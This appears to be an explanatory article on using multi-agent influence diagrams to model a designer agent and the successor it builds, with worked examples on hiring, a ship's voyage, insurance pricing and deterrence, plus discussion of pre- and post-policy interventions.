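# Multi-agent influence diagrams for modelling a designer agent and its successor

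## Background: agents that build agents, and diagrams of decisions

A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) is a graph of a situation in which several agents make decisions and each agent's payoff may depend on what the others decide. MAIDs are a game theory tool whose form comes from probability theory. They suit a problem that arises whenever one agent, the designer, builds another, its successor. The designer picks a design that fixes the successor's goals, what it can observe and which actions it can take. The successor then makes its own choices, and the designer's payoff depends on them.

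A designer agent building a successor is in roughly the position of a shop owner training a replacement. The replacement will meet customers and see prices that the owner never will, which is much of the reason to have one. The replacement may also care more about sales than about the shop's reputation. So to judge the plan, the owner has to predict what the replacement would do, rather than what the owner would do in the same job. The replacement's choices will depend on their pay, their access to the books and their power to sign contracts.

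### Robust delegation

The general form of the question comes from work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and interacts with it only through a controller. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same sort of parts. It can therefore change its own parts or build new agents, and it may have good reason to, because its present abilities may not be enough to achieve its goals.

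Demski and Garrabrant describe the result as a special kind of principal–agent problem. Economists use this term for situations in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests or information differ from its own. An ordinary principal chooses among existing people and tries to steer them with contracts. Here, the initial agent has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what its successor will be, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is much more intelligent.

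They call this family of problems robust delegation. The name goes back at least to October 2017, when the post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* appeared (its author had first tried the name "subagent alignment"). The post concerns a limited agent that directs a more powerful one and starts out in control only because it designs that agent.

*Robust Delegation* (2018), an earlier text of the same argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists three forms of the problem. A human may try to build an AI system that will help with the human's goals. An agent may want to be sure it can trust its own future selves. Or an AI system may have to build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy. The text's non-AI example is royal succession.

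Building a helper and staying the same over time can be treated as the same problem for an agent. The argument is that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so whatever the agent does today to keep its later self working for today's goals is the same kind of act as building a second agent to work for them. People feel a difference because they change themselves all the time and never build copies, which need not be true of other agents. In a diagram, an agent that expects its own goals to drift can therefore represent its later self as a separate player.

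MIRI gives two reasons why the problem is hard. First, an agent may be unable to specify exactly what it wants, and then it can hardly guarantee that a successor will pursue it. Second, delegation saves work only if the successor acts with some autonomy, which includes learning things the designer does not know. A MAID does not address the first difficulty, since whoever draws one must put numbers on the payoffs. It helps more with the second because it explicitly represents the successor's better information, although a successor far more capable than its designer may still be hard to predict.

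No known paper draws the designer and its successor as a MAID in exactly this way. The model here takes its problem from the literature on agents that build agents and its diagrams from a separate literature on modelling decisions. The diagrams need to be explained in steps.

### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities, called variables, together with the probabilities that link them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend directly on the first, and the first is called a parent of the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, so the graph is called directed and acyclic. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

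Take people who apply for a job. Some are hard-working and some are lazy, and some have a university degree. Two nodes are enough, with one arrow from Temperament to Degree. Suppose that half of all applicants are hard-working, and that the table at Degree is this:

| Temperament | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lazy | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Multiplication then gives the probability of any combination. An applicant is hard-working and has a degree with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and is lazy and has a degree with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. So about 73 per cent of graduates are hard-working (0.4 out of 0.55), against about 22 per cent of the others. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, state the general rule, in which $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $X_i$:

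$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid pa_i)$$

With two nodes, the graph saves no storage compared with a table of every combination. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most five parents each, the graph needs at most 960 stored numbers, while the table needs more than a billion (Fisher, 2019).

An influence diagram adds a decision-maker to a Bayesian network. Chance nodes work as they do in a Bayesian network and are usually drawn as circles or ovals. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, have values that an agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, have values that are the agent's payoffs, and their parents fully determine those values.

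*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives payoffs for a firm deciding whether to hire an applicant. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away, and gets 0 if it turns a lazy one away. The smallest diagram of this decision has three nodes, for Temperament, Hire and the firm's payoff, with arrows from the first two into the third. If half of applicants are hard workers, the firm expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 per applicant from hiring everyone and −0.5 from hiring nobody, so it should hire everyone.

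An arrow into a decision node means that the agent learns the parent's value before it chooses. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) draws these information edges dotted to distinguish them from the solid arrows of probabilistic dependence. Adding a Degree node to the hiring diagram, with an arrow from Temperament and an information edge to Hire, lets the firm treat graduates and non-graduates differently. Its best rule is to hire graduates and reject the rest, which raises its expected payoff to 0.8 (graduates contribute 0.4 × 3 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.9, and wrongly rejecting some hard workers reduces the payoff by 0.1). The diagram has no information edge from Temperament to Hire because the firm cannot observe temperament directly; adding one would raise the expected payoff to 1.5.

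### Several agents: the MAID

The table at Degree assumes that applicants study at fixed rates, but applicants choose whether to study, and they take into account what firms do. In the game that Hammond and colleagues describe, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and three years of university cost a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. If the firm hires only graduates, a hard worker ends up with 4 after a degree and 0 without one, and a lazy worker with 3 or 0. Everybody therefore studies, and the degree no longer separates the two groups. The firm's 0.8, which was calculated with applicants' behaviour held fixed, falls back to 0.5.

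The fix is to make Degree a decision node belonging to the worker and to give the worker a utility node. Vonk and colleagues make the same change in an example about deterrence, in which a country sends an adversary a vague or explicit warning. They first model the adversary's attack as a chance node with given probabilities. They then make the adversary a player who loses 1,000 by attacking a strong country and gains 1 by attacking a weak one. In one equilibrium of the resulting game, the adversary attacks only if the country is weak, and the wording of the warning makes no difference.

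Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced diagrams with several such players. In the notation of Hammond and colleagues, a MAID consists of:

- a set of agents $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$;
- a directed acyclic graph whose nodes $V$ fall into chance nodes $X$, decision nodes $D$ and utility nodes $U$, with each decision node and each utility node belonging to one agent ($D^i$ and $U^i$ for agent $i$);
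- a conditional probability table for every chance node, and for every utility node a function that turns the values of its parents into a number.

Decision nodes have no table, because the agents choose how to fill them in. Koller and Milch also require that utility nodes have no children. An agent may own several utility nodes, and its total payoff is their sum.

Their example shows how information edges work when agents observe different things. Alice wants an ocean view from a patio she may build, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks it. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see that the tree is sick and can pay for a tree doctor. When Alice later decides whether to build the patio, she knows whether a tree doctor came but not how healthy the tree is. The diagram therefore has an edge to Bob's decision from the tree's sickness but not from the poisoning,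 and an edge from Bob's decision to Alice's second one. Before she poisons the tree, Alice has to estimate how likely Bob is to call the doctor when he sees that it is sick. A designer has to estimate its successor's behaviour in the same way, but it also chooses the successor.

A game tree has a separate branch for every possible history and uses information sets to mark which histories a player cannot tell apart. A MAID has one node per variable and shows what a player does not know by leaving out an edge. Koller and Milch show that a MAID can be exponentially smaller than the corresponding game tree, but a naive MAID can be exponentially larger when the game's branches differ substantially.

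### Policies, expected utility and equilibrium

A decision rule for a decision node is a probability distribution over the options there, one distribution for each state of what the decider observes. "Hire graduates, reject everyone else" is a decision rule in which all the probabilities happen to be 0 or 1. One agent's decision rules together make up its policy, and a policy profile contains a decision rule for every decision node of every agent. (Koller and Milch say "strategy profile" for the same thing.)

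A decision rule has exactly the form of a conditional probability table. Put a rule into a decision node and the node becomes a chance node; do so everywhere and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. Under a policy profile $\pi$ the probability of any full outcome is therefore a product, as before:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(x,d,u)=\prod_{V\in X\cup U}\Pr(v\mid pa_V)\cdot\prod_{D}\pi_D(d\mid pa_D)$$

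The first product comes from the world and the second from the agents. The expected utility of agent $i$ adds up, over its utility nodes, each possible payoff weighted by the probability of the parent values that produce it:

$$EU^i(\pi)=\sum_{U\in U^i}\;\sum_{pa_U}U(pa_U)\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(pa_U)$$

For the firm, the parent values are pairs of a temperament and a hiring decision. If everyone studies and the firm hires graduates, the only possible pairs are "hard-working, hired" and "lazy, hired", each with probability one half. This gives the 0.5 found above.

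A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its own policy while all the others keep theirs. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\hat{\pi}^i$,

$$EU^i(\pi)\;\ge\;EU^i(\hat{\pi}^i,\pi^{-i}),$$

where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$.

Three profiles of the hiring game illustrate the definition, again assuming that half the applicants are hard-working. In the first, nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. This is a Nash equilibrium because a degree would lower a worker's payoff without improving their chance of being hired, and the firm gets 0.5 rather than the −0.5 it would get from rejecting everyone. In the second, everyone studies and the firm hires only graduates. This is also an equilibrium, because a worker of either kind who skipped university would lose the job, and the firm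 loses nothing by refusing non-graduates when none apply.

In the third profile, hard workers study, lazy workers do not, and the firm hires graduates. This profile is the best one for the firm, which gets 1.5, as much as it would if it could observe temperament directly. But it is not an equilibrium, because a lazy worker would gain 3 by going to university, so the firm cannot rely on lazy workers to stay away.

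### Reading independence off the graph

Koller and Milch use d-separation, an older tool for Bayesian networks, to test whether one decision in a MAID depends on another, a relation they call strategic relevance. D-separation shows from the arrows alone whether learning about one variable can still change the probabilities of another when the values of certain other variables are already known.

Information travels along paths. A path is a sequence of neighbouring nodes without repeats, and it can follow arrows in either direction. At each interior node, the path has one of three shapes, and teaching slides from the University of San Francisco give an everyday example of each.

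In a chain, the arrows all point the same way. Rain makes the pavement wet and a wet pavement is slippery, so learning that it rained makes it more likely that the pavement is slippery. Knowing the middle node blocks this path, so someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about how slippery it is from hearing that it rained.

In a fork, the middle node is a common cause. Children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of the same age, the connection disappears. Again, knowing the middle node's value blocks the path.

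A collider is a common effect, and it behaves the opposite way. Suppose that rain and a lawn sprinkler each have probability one half, independently, and that either one is sure to wet the grass. If nobody has looked at the grass, learning that the sprinkler was on doesn't change the probability of rain. Seeing wet grass raises that probability to two thirds. Then learning that the sprinkler was on returns it to one half, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. A collider blocks the path as long as its middle node is unknown. Learning the value of that node opens the path, as does learning about anything further downstream, such as wet shoes on somebody who has just crossed the lawn.

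A set $Y$ of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in $Y$, or a collider whose middle node and all its descendants are outside $Y$. If $Y$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Y$ whatever probabilities the tables contain.

The same procedure works on a MAID if the decision nodes are treated as chance nodes. Hammond and colleagues apply it to the payoffs of the worker and the firm. When nothing is known, several paths connect the two payoffs, including one that forks at Temperament and one that forks at the hiring decision. Knowing the temperament and the hiring decision blocks every path, so the firm's payoff then gives no further information about the worker's.

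The guarantee holds in one direction only. An open path means that some choice of numbers makes the two variables dependent, but a particular choice may not. In the hiring game, the firm's payoff is a collider between Temperament and Hire, so conditioning on the payoff opens a path between them. But the payoff takes a different value for each of the four combinations (3, −2, −1 and 0), so anyone who knows it already knows both the temperament and the decision, and learning one adds nothing about the other. The dependence would appear if two combinations had the same payoff. For example, if rejecting a hard worker and hiring a lazy one both gave −2, then at that payoff, learning that the firm hired would also reveal that the worker was lazy.

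## Drawing the diagram of a designer and its successor

Drawing a MAID for a designer takes five steps, which apply Koller and Milch's definitions to the designer's problem. The modeller first lists the designs the designer could choose, then adds a decision node for the successor. The third step is to work out what each agent will know when it chooses, and to draw an information edge for each of those things. The modeller then gives each agent its own utility nodes, and finally adds the remaining edges only where one variable directly influences another. An invented example about a ship illustrates each step.

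### The ship

A designer has a ship in harbour that can either sail tomorrow or wait. The weather tomorrow will be calm with probability 0.7 and stormy with probability 0.3. The designer has to settle everything tonight, before it knows the weather. But it can build a successor that will be on board tomorrow, see the weather and decide then. The designer has four options:

- A full-objective successor costs 2 to build. It has the designer's own payoffs, apart from the building cost.
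- An output-only successor costs nothing. It values sailing at 10 and waiting at 6, whatever the weather.
- A penalised successor costs 1. It is an output-only successor with a device that fines it 5 for sailing in a storm. The device also reduces the designer's loss in that case from 20 to 10, and the successor can see that it has the device.
- With no successor, the designer pays nothing and gives the order to sail or wait itself, without seeing the weather.

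The payoffs, before building costs, are these:

| | Sail in calm | Wait in calm | Sail in storm | Wait in storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, unless the successor is penalised | 10 | 6 | −20 | 4 |
| Designer with a penalised successor | 10 | 6 | −10 | 4 |
| Full-objective successor | 10 | 6 | −20 | 4 |
| Output-only successor | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Penalised successor | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

### Nodes and edges

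Six nodes are enough for the ship:

| Node | Kind and owner | Values | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | chance | calm, stormy | none |
| Design | decision, Designer | full-objective; output-only; penalised; no successor, sail; no successor, wait | none |
| Choice | decision, Successor | sail, wait | Weather, Design |
| Voyage | utility, Designer | the designer's payoffs above | Weather, Design, Choice |
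| Building cost | utility, Designer | −2, 0, −1, 0, 0 | Design |
| Successor's payoff | utility, Successor | the successor's payoffs above; 0 if there is none | Weather, Design, Choice |

"No successor" takes up two values of Design because a designer that builds nothing must also give an order. The designer learns nothing between choosing not to build and choosing the order, so it can make both choices in a single decision.

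Each entry in the last column is an edge, which makes nine in all. The two edges into Choice are information edges. If a penalised successor sails in a storm, for example, the designer's two utility nodes give it −10 − 1 = −11 in total, and the successor gets 5. In general, write $d$ for the design, $w$ for the weather, $c$ for the successor's choice, $V$ for the voyage payoff and $k$ for the cost of building. The designer's expected utility is then

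$$EU^{\text{Designer}}(\pi)=\sum_{d}\pi_D(d)\Big[\sum_{w}P(w)\sum_{c}\pi_S(c\mid w,d)\,V(w,d,c)-k(d)\Big],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the decision rule at Design and $\pi_S$ the one at Choice. The successor's expected utility has the same form, with its own payoff in place of $V$ and no building cost.

The missing edges matter as much as the drawn ones. No edge runs from Weather to Design because the designer chooses tonight, before seeing the weather, and no edge runs from Design to Weather because no design can change the weather. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, make a similar point about the hiring game, where a government can tax or reward workers and firms but is unlikely to be able to change how hard-working people are.

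The diagram has a direct edge from Design to Voyage because the device reduces storm damage even if the successor's behaviour stays the same, and because the two "no successor" options determine by themselves whether the ship sails. Every design also affects the designer's payoff by changing what the successor does, but that influence already runs through Choice, so it doesn't justify a direct edge. If the menu held only the full-objective and output-only successors, the direct edge should be removed. Hammond and colleagues leave out the edge from the worker's degree to the firm's payoff for the same reason, since the firm cares about temperament and the degree is only a clue to it.

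### A menu of designs, or a separate game for each

The Design node makes the choice of successor part of the game. Alternatively, one can draw a separate diagram for each design, without a Design node, and write the successor's payoffs under that design into its utility node. The designer then solves each diagram and picks the design that gives it the most utility.

Hammond and colleagues supply the theory for this second approach in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. They give every node an extra parent that holds its probability table, payoff function or decision rule. Changing an agent's payoffs then means changing the value of one of these extra parents. If the agents learn of the change before they choose their policies, they knowingly play a slightly different game.

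Their worked example, based on the UK home insurance market, shows why each version has to be solved again. Two insurers compete for customers, 28 per cent of whom never switch provider. In the model's solution, an insurer charges new customers £206, which just covers its costs, and renewing customers £244. The regulator proposed a ban on charging the two groups different prices and expected customers to be better off on average. But in the new solution the insurers respond to the ban by raising their prices, one to £288 and the other to £250 for all customers, and the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, the gain rises to £72. A designer that changes its successor's payoffs and assumes the successor will behave as before makes the same mistake as a regulator that assumes prices will stay the same after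 the ban.

Separate diagrams are smaller and easier to read, and they suit a designer that only wants to compare a few candidates. But Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the numbers in the game they are playing, so drawing one game per design implies that everyone knows which design the designer chose. A Design node is better if some agent may not know this, for example a rival captain who has to guess what kind of successor is on the other ship. The node also lets the designer randomise between designs.

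For the ship, the two approaches give each design the same value, provided the successor does what is best for itself under every design, including those the designer does not pick.

### One agent or two

With a full-objective successor, Choice could be drawn as a later decision of the designer's instead of a second agent's. The successor's payoffs differ from the designer's only by the building cost, which has already been spent when the successor acts and so cannot affect whether sailing is better than waiting. Drawing it this way would also remove one utility node from the diagram.

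This does not work for an output-only successor. If it and the designer were one agent, that agent would add their payoffs. In a storm it would compare −20 + 10 = −10 for sailing with 4 + 6 = 10 for waiting, and it would wait. A real output-only successor would sail, because it ignores the designer's −20. Since the menu includes both kinds of successor, the ship's diagram needs two agents.

Memory can also be a reason to model the successor as a second agent. Koller and Milch's solution method assumes that an agent never forgets what it has done or observed. In the diagram, each of an agent's decisions, and everything it knew at the time, must therefore have information edges to all its later decisions. This causes no difficulty in the ship example, where the designer knows nothing about the weather when it picks a design. But if the designer had first studied a secret forecast, modelling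 Choice as its own later decision would require an edge from the forecast to Choice. A separate successor would need that edge only if the designer passed the forecast on.

The designer and its successor can arguably be drawn as a single agent if the successor is the designer at a later date, with the same goals and memories. The choice between one agent and two also affects which policy profiles count as equilibria, because a single agent can revise both decisions together, which two separate agents cannot do.

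### What the successor knows about its design

The information edge from Design to Choice means that the successor knows which kind of successor it is. It is hard to see how it could fail to know its own objective. Without the edge, it would have only two situations to plan for, calm and stormy, and would have to use the same plan under every design. It would also have to infer its probable objective from what the designer was likely to build. That would be strange, since an output-only successor can prefer sailing to waiting without knowing anything about its origins.

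A designer could hide the device, however. One way to draw this is to add a node for what the successor can see of its design, and to run the information edge from that node instead of from Design. The new node has the same value whether or not the device is there. The successor may still suspect the device. In a Nash equilibrium where the designer always fits the device, the successor's policy is a best response to the designer's, so the successor behaves as though it knew the device was there.

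Drawing a successor that does not know such devices exist requires a different method. Mishra and colleagues work out what happens when only some agents know about a change to the game. An agent unaware of the change chooses its policy for the original game and keeps it when the change takes effect.

One example applies the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each get two years if both defect and one year if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets five years. Now suppose the rules change so that both go free if both cooperate, but only Alice learns of the change. Bob defects as before. Alice believes that mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, so she may cooperate. If she does so half the time, the prisoners' expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, because only Alice knows about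 the change.

Alice would act the same way if the offer were a bluff. The ship's equivalent of a bluff is a dummy device. A successor that believed the device was real would value sailing in a storm at 5 instead of 10, and the designer would never have to collect a fine. A successor that didn't know about a real device would act like an ordinary output-only successor and then be fined.

If a change leaves everyone's best choice the same, it doesn't matter who knows about it. Mishra and colleagues give the example of raising the sentence for mutual defection from two years to three. Both prisoners still defect, whether or not they know about the change. The same holds for the device's second effect, the reduction in storm damage. It benefits only the designer, so knowing about it is of no use to the successor.

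### The option of building nothing

"No successor" fits awkwardly into the diagram because the Choice node remains even when there is nobody to make the decision. A decision rule for the successor has to cover ten situations (five values of Design, two kinds of weather), and in four of them the successor does not exist. The rule's choices in those four situations affect nobody's payoff, and there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to fill them in with "sail" or "wait". Every solution of the game therefore comes in at least 16 versions that differ only in what a nonexistent successor would do.

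Hammond and colleagues encountered such empty situations in *Equilibrium Refinements* when they converted game trees into MAIDs. They enter a payoff of 0 for combinations of values that the tree does not contain, and they treat two policies as the same if they differ only in null decision contexts. By their definition, a context is null if it can never occur or if every player gets 0 in it whatever anyone does. The four rows do not quite meet this definition, because the designer still gets its 10 or −20 when it gives the orders itself. But it is still safe to treat the 16 versions as the same, since no payoff depends on the differences between them.

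A game tree does not have this problem, because a branch can stop early. In a tree for the ship, the three designs with a successor lead to 12 endings (three designs, two kinds of weather, two choices), and the two options without a successor lead to four, for a total of 16. Koller and Milch's method for turning a MAID into a tree sends every path through every decision, so it produces 20 endings, some of them duplicates.

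Four extra endings are manageable, but the number of unnecessary entries grows quickly with the number of decisions the successor makes. If it made ten yes-or-no decisions during the voyage and the designer's payoff depended on all of them, the payoff table would need 4,096 entries for the two options without a successor, although four would be enough.

This happens because an edge in a MAID is either present or absent, so a single edge cannot show that the designer's payoff depends on Choice under three values of Design but not under the other two. Koller and Milch recommend explicitly recording which dependencies hold only in certain circumstances, to combine the strengths of trees and MAIDs. Hammond and colleagues point out that if the tables are stored as small trees, a MAID never needs more space than the game tree. Even then, the drawing does not show that one option ends the game early.

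Another way to draw the option is to give the designer a second decision node, Orders, with an information edge from Design but none from Weather. This is worthwhile if the designer can learn something between deciding not to build and giving the order, for example by reading a barometer. But this diagram has two nodes that can be idle, because Orders has no effect whenever there is a successor. Converting it gives 32 endings for the same 16 outcomes.

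The designer could also leave the option of building no successor out of the diagram, calculate separately how well it would do alone, and compare that with the best of the three successors. For the ship, this gives the right answer with less work. This method fails once other agents can respond to whether a successor exists, because their responses then belong in the same game.

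## Choosing between a chance node and a decision node for the successor

The designer could also draw the successor's choice as a chance node, as it does the weather, and assign a probability that the ship will sail. The result would be an ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker, which is easier to solve than a game.

Formally, the two diagrams are close, because a decision node with a fixed rule is simply a chance node. In *Equilibrium Refinements*, Hammond and colleagues also let a modeller fix the rules at only some of the decision nodes and leave the rest as decisions. Fixing the successor's rule at Choice therefore leaves a problem with a single decision, Design. The rule enters the designer's expected utility only as a set of probabilities, so the same probabilities from any other source would give the same result. For the three designs with a successor, the right probabilities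 of sailing are these:

| Design | Calm | Stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-objective | 1 | 0 |
| Output-only | 1 | 1 |
| Penalised | 1 | 0 |

A designer that had this table could draw Choice as a chance node and lose nothing. The difficulties are where the designer gets the table and whether it recalculates the table when it changes the design.

### A table copied from another design

Suppose the designer has only watched full-objective successors, which sailed whenever the weather was calm and waited in every storm. The designer records this behaviour as a fixed response table and uses it for every successor it could choose. This amounts to deleting the edge from Design to Choice in the diagram, because the probability of sailing no longer depends on the design.

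Under this table, the full-objective and output-only successors both seem to earn the designer 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 before building costs. The full-objective successor costs 2 to build, which leaves 6.2. The output-only successor costs nothing, so the designer builds it, expecting 8.2. But an output-only successor sails in storms too, so the designer gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, less than the 5.4 it would have got by building nothing and keeping the ship in harbour.

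The designer's records are accurate, but more of them would not help. After ten thousand voyages, it would know very precisely how full-objective successors behave, but it needs to know how an output-only one would. For an extra cost of 2, the designer gets a successor that waits in storms, and the fixed response table predicts the same behaviour from every other design without that cost.

The error also has a predictable direction. If two designs differ only in the successor's objective and the building cost, the objective can affect the designer only through Choice. A fixed response table removes that influence, so the designer will always prefer the cheaper design, however bad the successor's objective is.

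### Designs that nobody has tried

The designer could repair the chance node by keeping separate records for each design. After a few bad voyages with output-only successors, it would learn that they sail in storms, and a chance node based on both sets of records would give the right values for both designs. However, the designer would still have no records for the penalised successor.

Let $q$ be the probability that a penalised successor sails in a storm, and assume that it sails in calm weather like the others. The design is then worth

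$$0.7\times 10+0.3\,[-10q+4(1-q)]-1=7.2-4.2q$$

to the designer. One could argue that a penalised successor is an output-only successor with a device attached, and copy $q=1$ from the output-only records. The design would then be worth 3. One could also argue that the device exists to make the successor behave like a full-objective one, and copy $q=0$, which gives 7.2. The full-objective successor is worth 6.2, so the penalised one is the better choice only if $q$ is below about 0.24. The records do not show which side of that line it falls on.

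With a decision node, the designer can derive the missing row. The fine lowers the successor's payoff for sailing in a storm from 10 to 5, which is less than the 6 it gets for waiting. So it waits, and $q$ is 0.

This derivation also requires knowing the successor's payoffs and assuming that the successor acts on them. A designer is better placed to supply those payoffs than most modellers of other people's behaviour, because it chooses the successor's objective. This advantage shrinks if the designer cannot tell exactly which objective it has built in.

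### Changes before and after the successor chooses its policy

The theory of causal games has names for the two calculations. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows represent causes, so a modeller can use it to calculate the effect of an intervention, which is a change made to the game from outside. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al.) calls an intervention pre-policy if the agents learn of it before they choose their policies and can respond to it, and post-policy if it takes effect after they have chosen. After a post-policy intervention, the agents keep their policies even if these are no longer the best ones. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then solves it, while for a post-policy intervention one solves the original game and then makes the change.

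One example adds a lottery for university places to the hiring game, so that each worker has an even chance of studying, whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery when it sets its hiring rule, it ignores degrees, which now carry no information, and hires everybody. A worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25, because the job is worth 5 and studying lowers the payoff of half the workers by an average of 1.5. If the firm was already hiring only graduates and is not told about the lottery, it keeps that rule. Half of the workers then miss out on a job, and the expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

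Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction concerns what the agents know when they decide, not the order in which they move. The ship's successor acts after the designer in either case. The choice of node depends on whether the successor's policy responds to the objective it actually has.

A designer that models the successor with a fixed response table makes the post-policy calculation. It holds a full-objective successor's policy fixed and swaps in the output-only successor's payoffs, which gives 8.2. With a decision node, the designer makes the pre-policy calculation, swapping the payoffs first and then working out what the successor would do, which gives 1. The pre-policy calculation is the right one here because a successor has its objective before it chooses between sailing and waiting.

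For other changes, the post-policy calculation is right. If the designer secretly fitted the device to an output-only successor that had already chosen its policy, the successor would keep sailing in storms. The designer would gain only the reduction in damage and would get 7 − 3 − 1 = 3.

In Vonk and colleagues' deterrence example, a country warns an adversary. The example shows how using a chance node can mislead beyond the ship example. The country is strong or weak with equal probability. Its payoff is 1 if the adversary does not attack, 0 if it is attacked while strong and −1 if it is attacked while weak. When the attack is modelled as the adversary's decision, the game has eight Nash equilibria. In one of them, strong countries send explicit warnings, weak countries send vague ones, and the adversary attacks only weak countries.

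In this equilibrium, a country that sends an explicit warning expects a payoff of 1. An analyst who modelled the attack as a chance node, using past warnings and attacks to estimate its probabilities, would find that explicit warnings had always worked and would recommend sending them every time. But Vonk and colleagues calculate that if allies forced the country to send an explicit warning every time, its expected payoff would be 0, because half the time it would be weak and the adversary would attack anyway.

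A more careful analyst would also record whether each country was strong, but would have no data on weak countries that sent an explicit warning, because none ever did. As with the penalised successor, the analyst can fill this gap using the adversary's payoffs. Attacking a weak country gains the adversary 1 whatever the warning, so it attacks. Vonk and colleagues treat the forced warning as a post-policy intervention, but here the pre-policy calculation gives the same result, because the adversary would have no reason to change its policy if it knew the warning was forced.

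### Subjective probability or equilibrium

A dispute in the journal *Management Science* concerned whether a player should treat another player's act as just another uncertain event. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what follows for game theory if probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. On this view, a player forms beliefs about what the others will do and picks the act with the highest expected utility. In a diagram, the other players' decisions become chance nodes.

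Kadane and Larkey conclude that, on this view, some of game theory's standard distinctions seem unimportant, including those between two-player and many-player games and between zero-sum and other games. The distinction between single and repeated play seems more important than usual. In terms of the diagram, the reason seems to be that the number of other players and their interests affect only how one arrives at the probabilities, whereas repeated play provides data for them.

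John Harsanyi replied in the same issue, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He defended solution concepts, rules such as Nash equilibrium that pick out the policy profiles rational players could follow. He objected that a theorist who rejects them discards the useful information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that solution concepts can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational. Kadane and Larkey answered, Harsanyi (1982) wrote a rejoinder, and *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* later added some empirical results.

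The fixed response table wastes information in the way Harsanyi objected to, because the designer knows the output-only successor's payoffs and ignores them. But the subjective view doesn't require the designer to ignore them. A designer with sensible beliefs would use the payoffs and be almost certain that an output-only successor will sail in a storm.

The two sides nearly agree about the ship because the successor sees its design before it acts, so it does not have to guess what the designer did. The designer needs to assume only that the successor will do what is best for itself. The dispute matters more when each player has to guess what the other will do, for example when the designer can hide the device. Many beliefs may then be consistent with knowing that both players are rational. A Nash equilibrium narrows them down by requiring each player's policy to be a best response to the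 other's actual policy. Someone who takes the subjective view would ask why the designer should expect the successor to follow its equilibrium policy.

In adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks proposed in 2009, the analyst advises one party and treats the opponent's act as a chance node. The analyst sets that node's probabilities by modelling the opponent's own decision problem, with probability distributions for any payoffs and beliefs that are uncertain, and solving it for many random draws from these distributions. The probability of each act is the share of draws in which it is the opponent's best choice. The method was designed for opponents such as terrorists, but the calculation works for any other decision-maker.

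In the ship example, the method lets the designer be unsure of the successor's payoffs. Suppose the designer thinks the value an output-only successor places on sailing is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12, instead of knowing that it is exactly 10. With the device fitted, the successor sails in a storm if this value minus the fine of 5 is more than 6, so the value has to be above 11. The probability of this, $q$, is 0.25, so the penalised successor is worth 7.2 − 4.2 × 0.25 = 6.15. This is slightly less than the full-objective successor's 6.2, so the uncertainty changes which successor the designer should build, even though its best guess for the value of sailing is still 10.

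Solving the other party's problem can lead to a regress. If the opponent cannot see what the analyst's side has done, it has to guess, and its guess may depend on what it thinks that side guesses about the opponent, and so on. The analyst has to stop at some level and assign a probability. There is no regress on the ship, because the successor observes its design.

### Would the successor adapt?

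All of these ways of deriving the successor's behaviour assume that it responds to its payoffs. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent in a similar way, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is one, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

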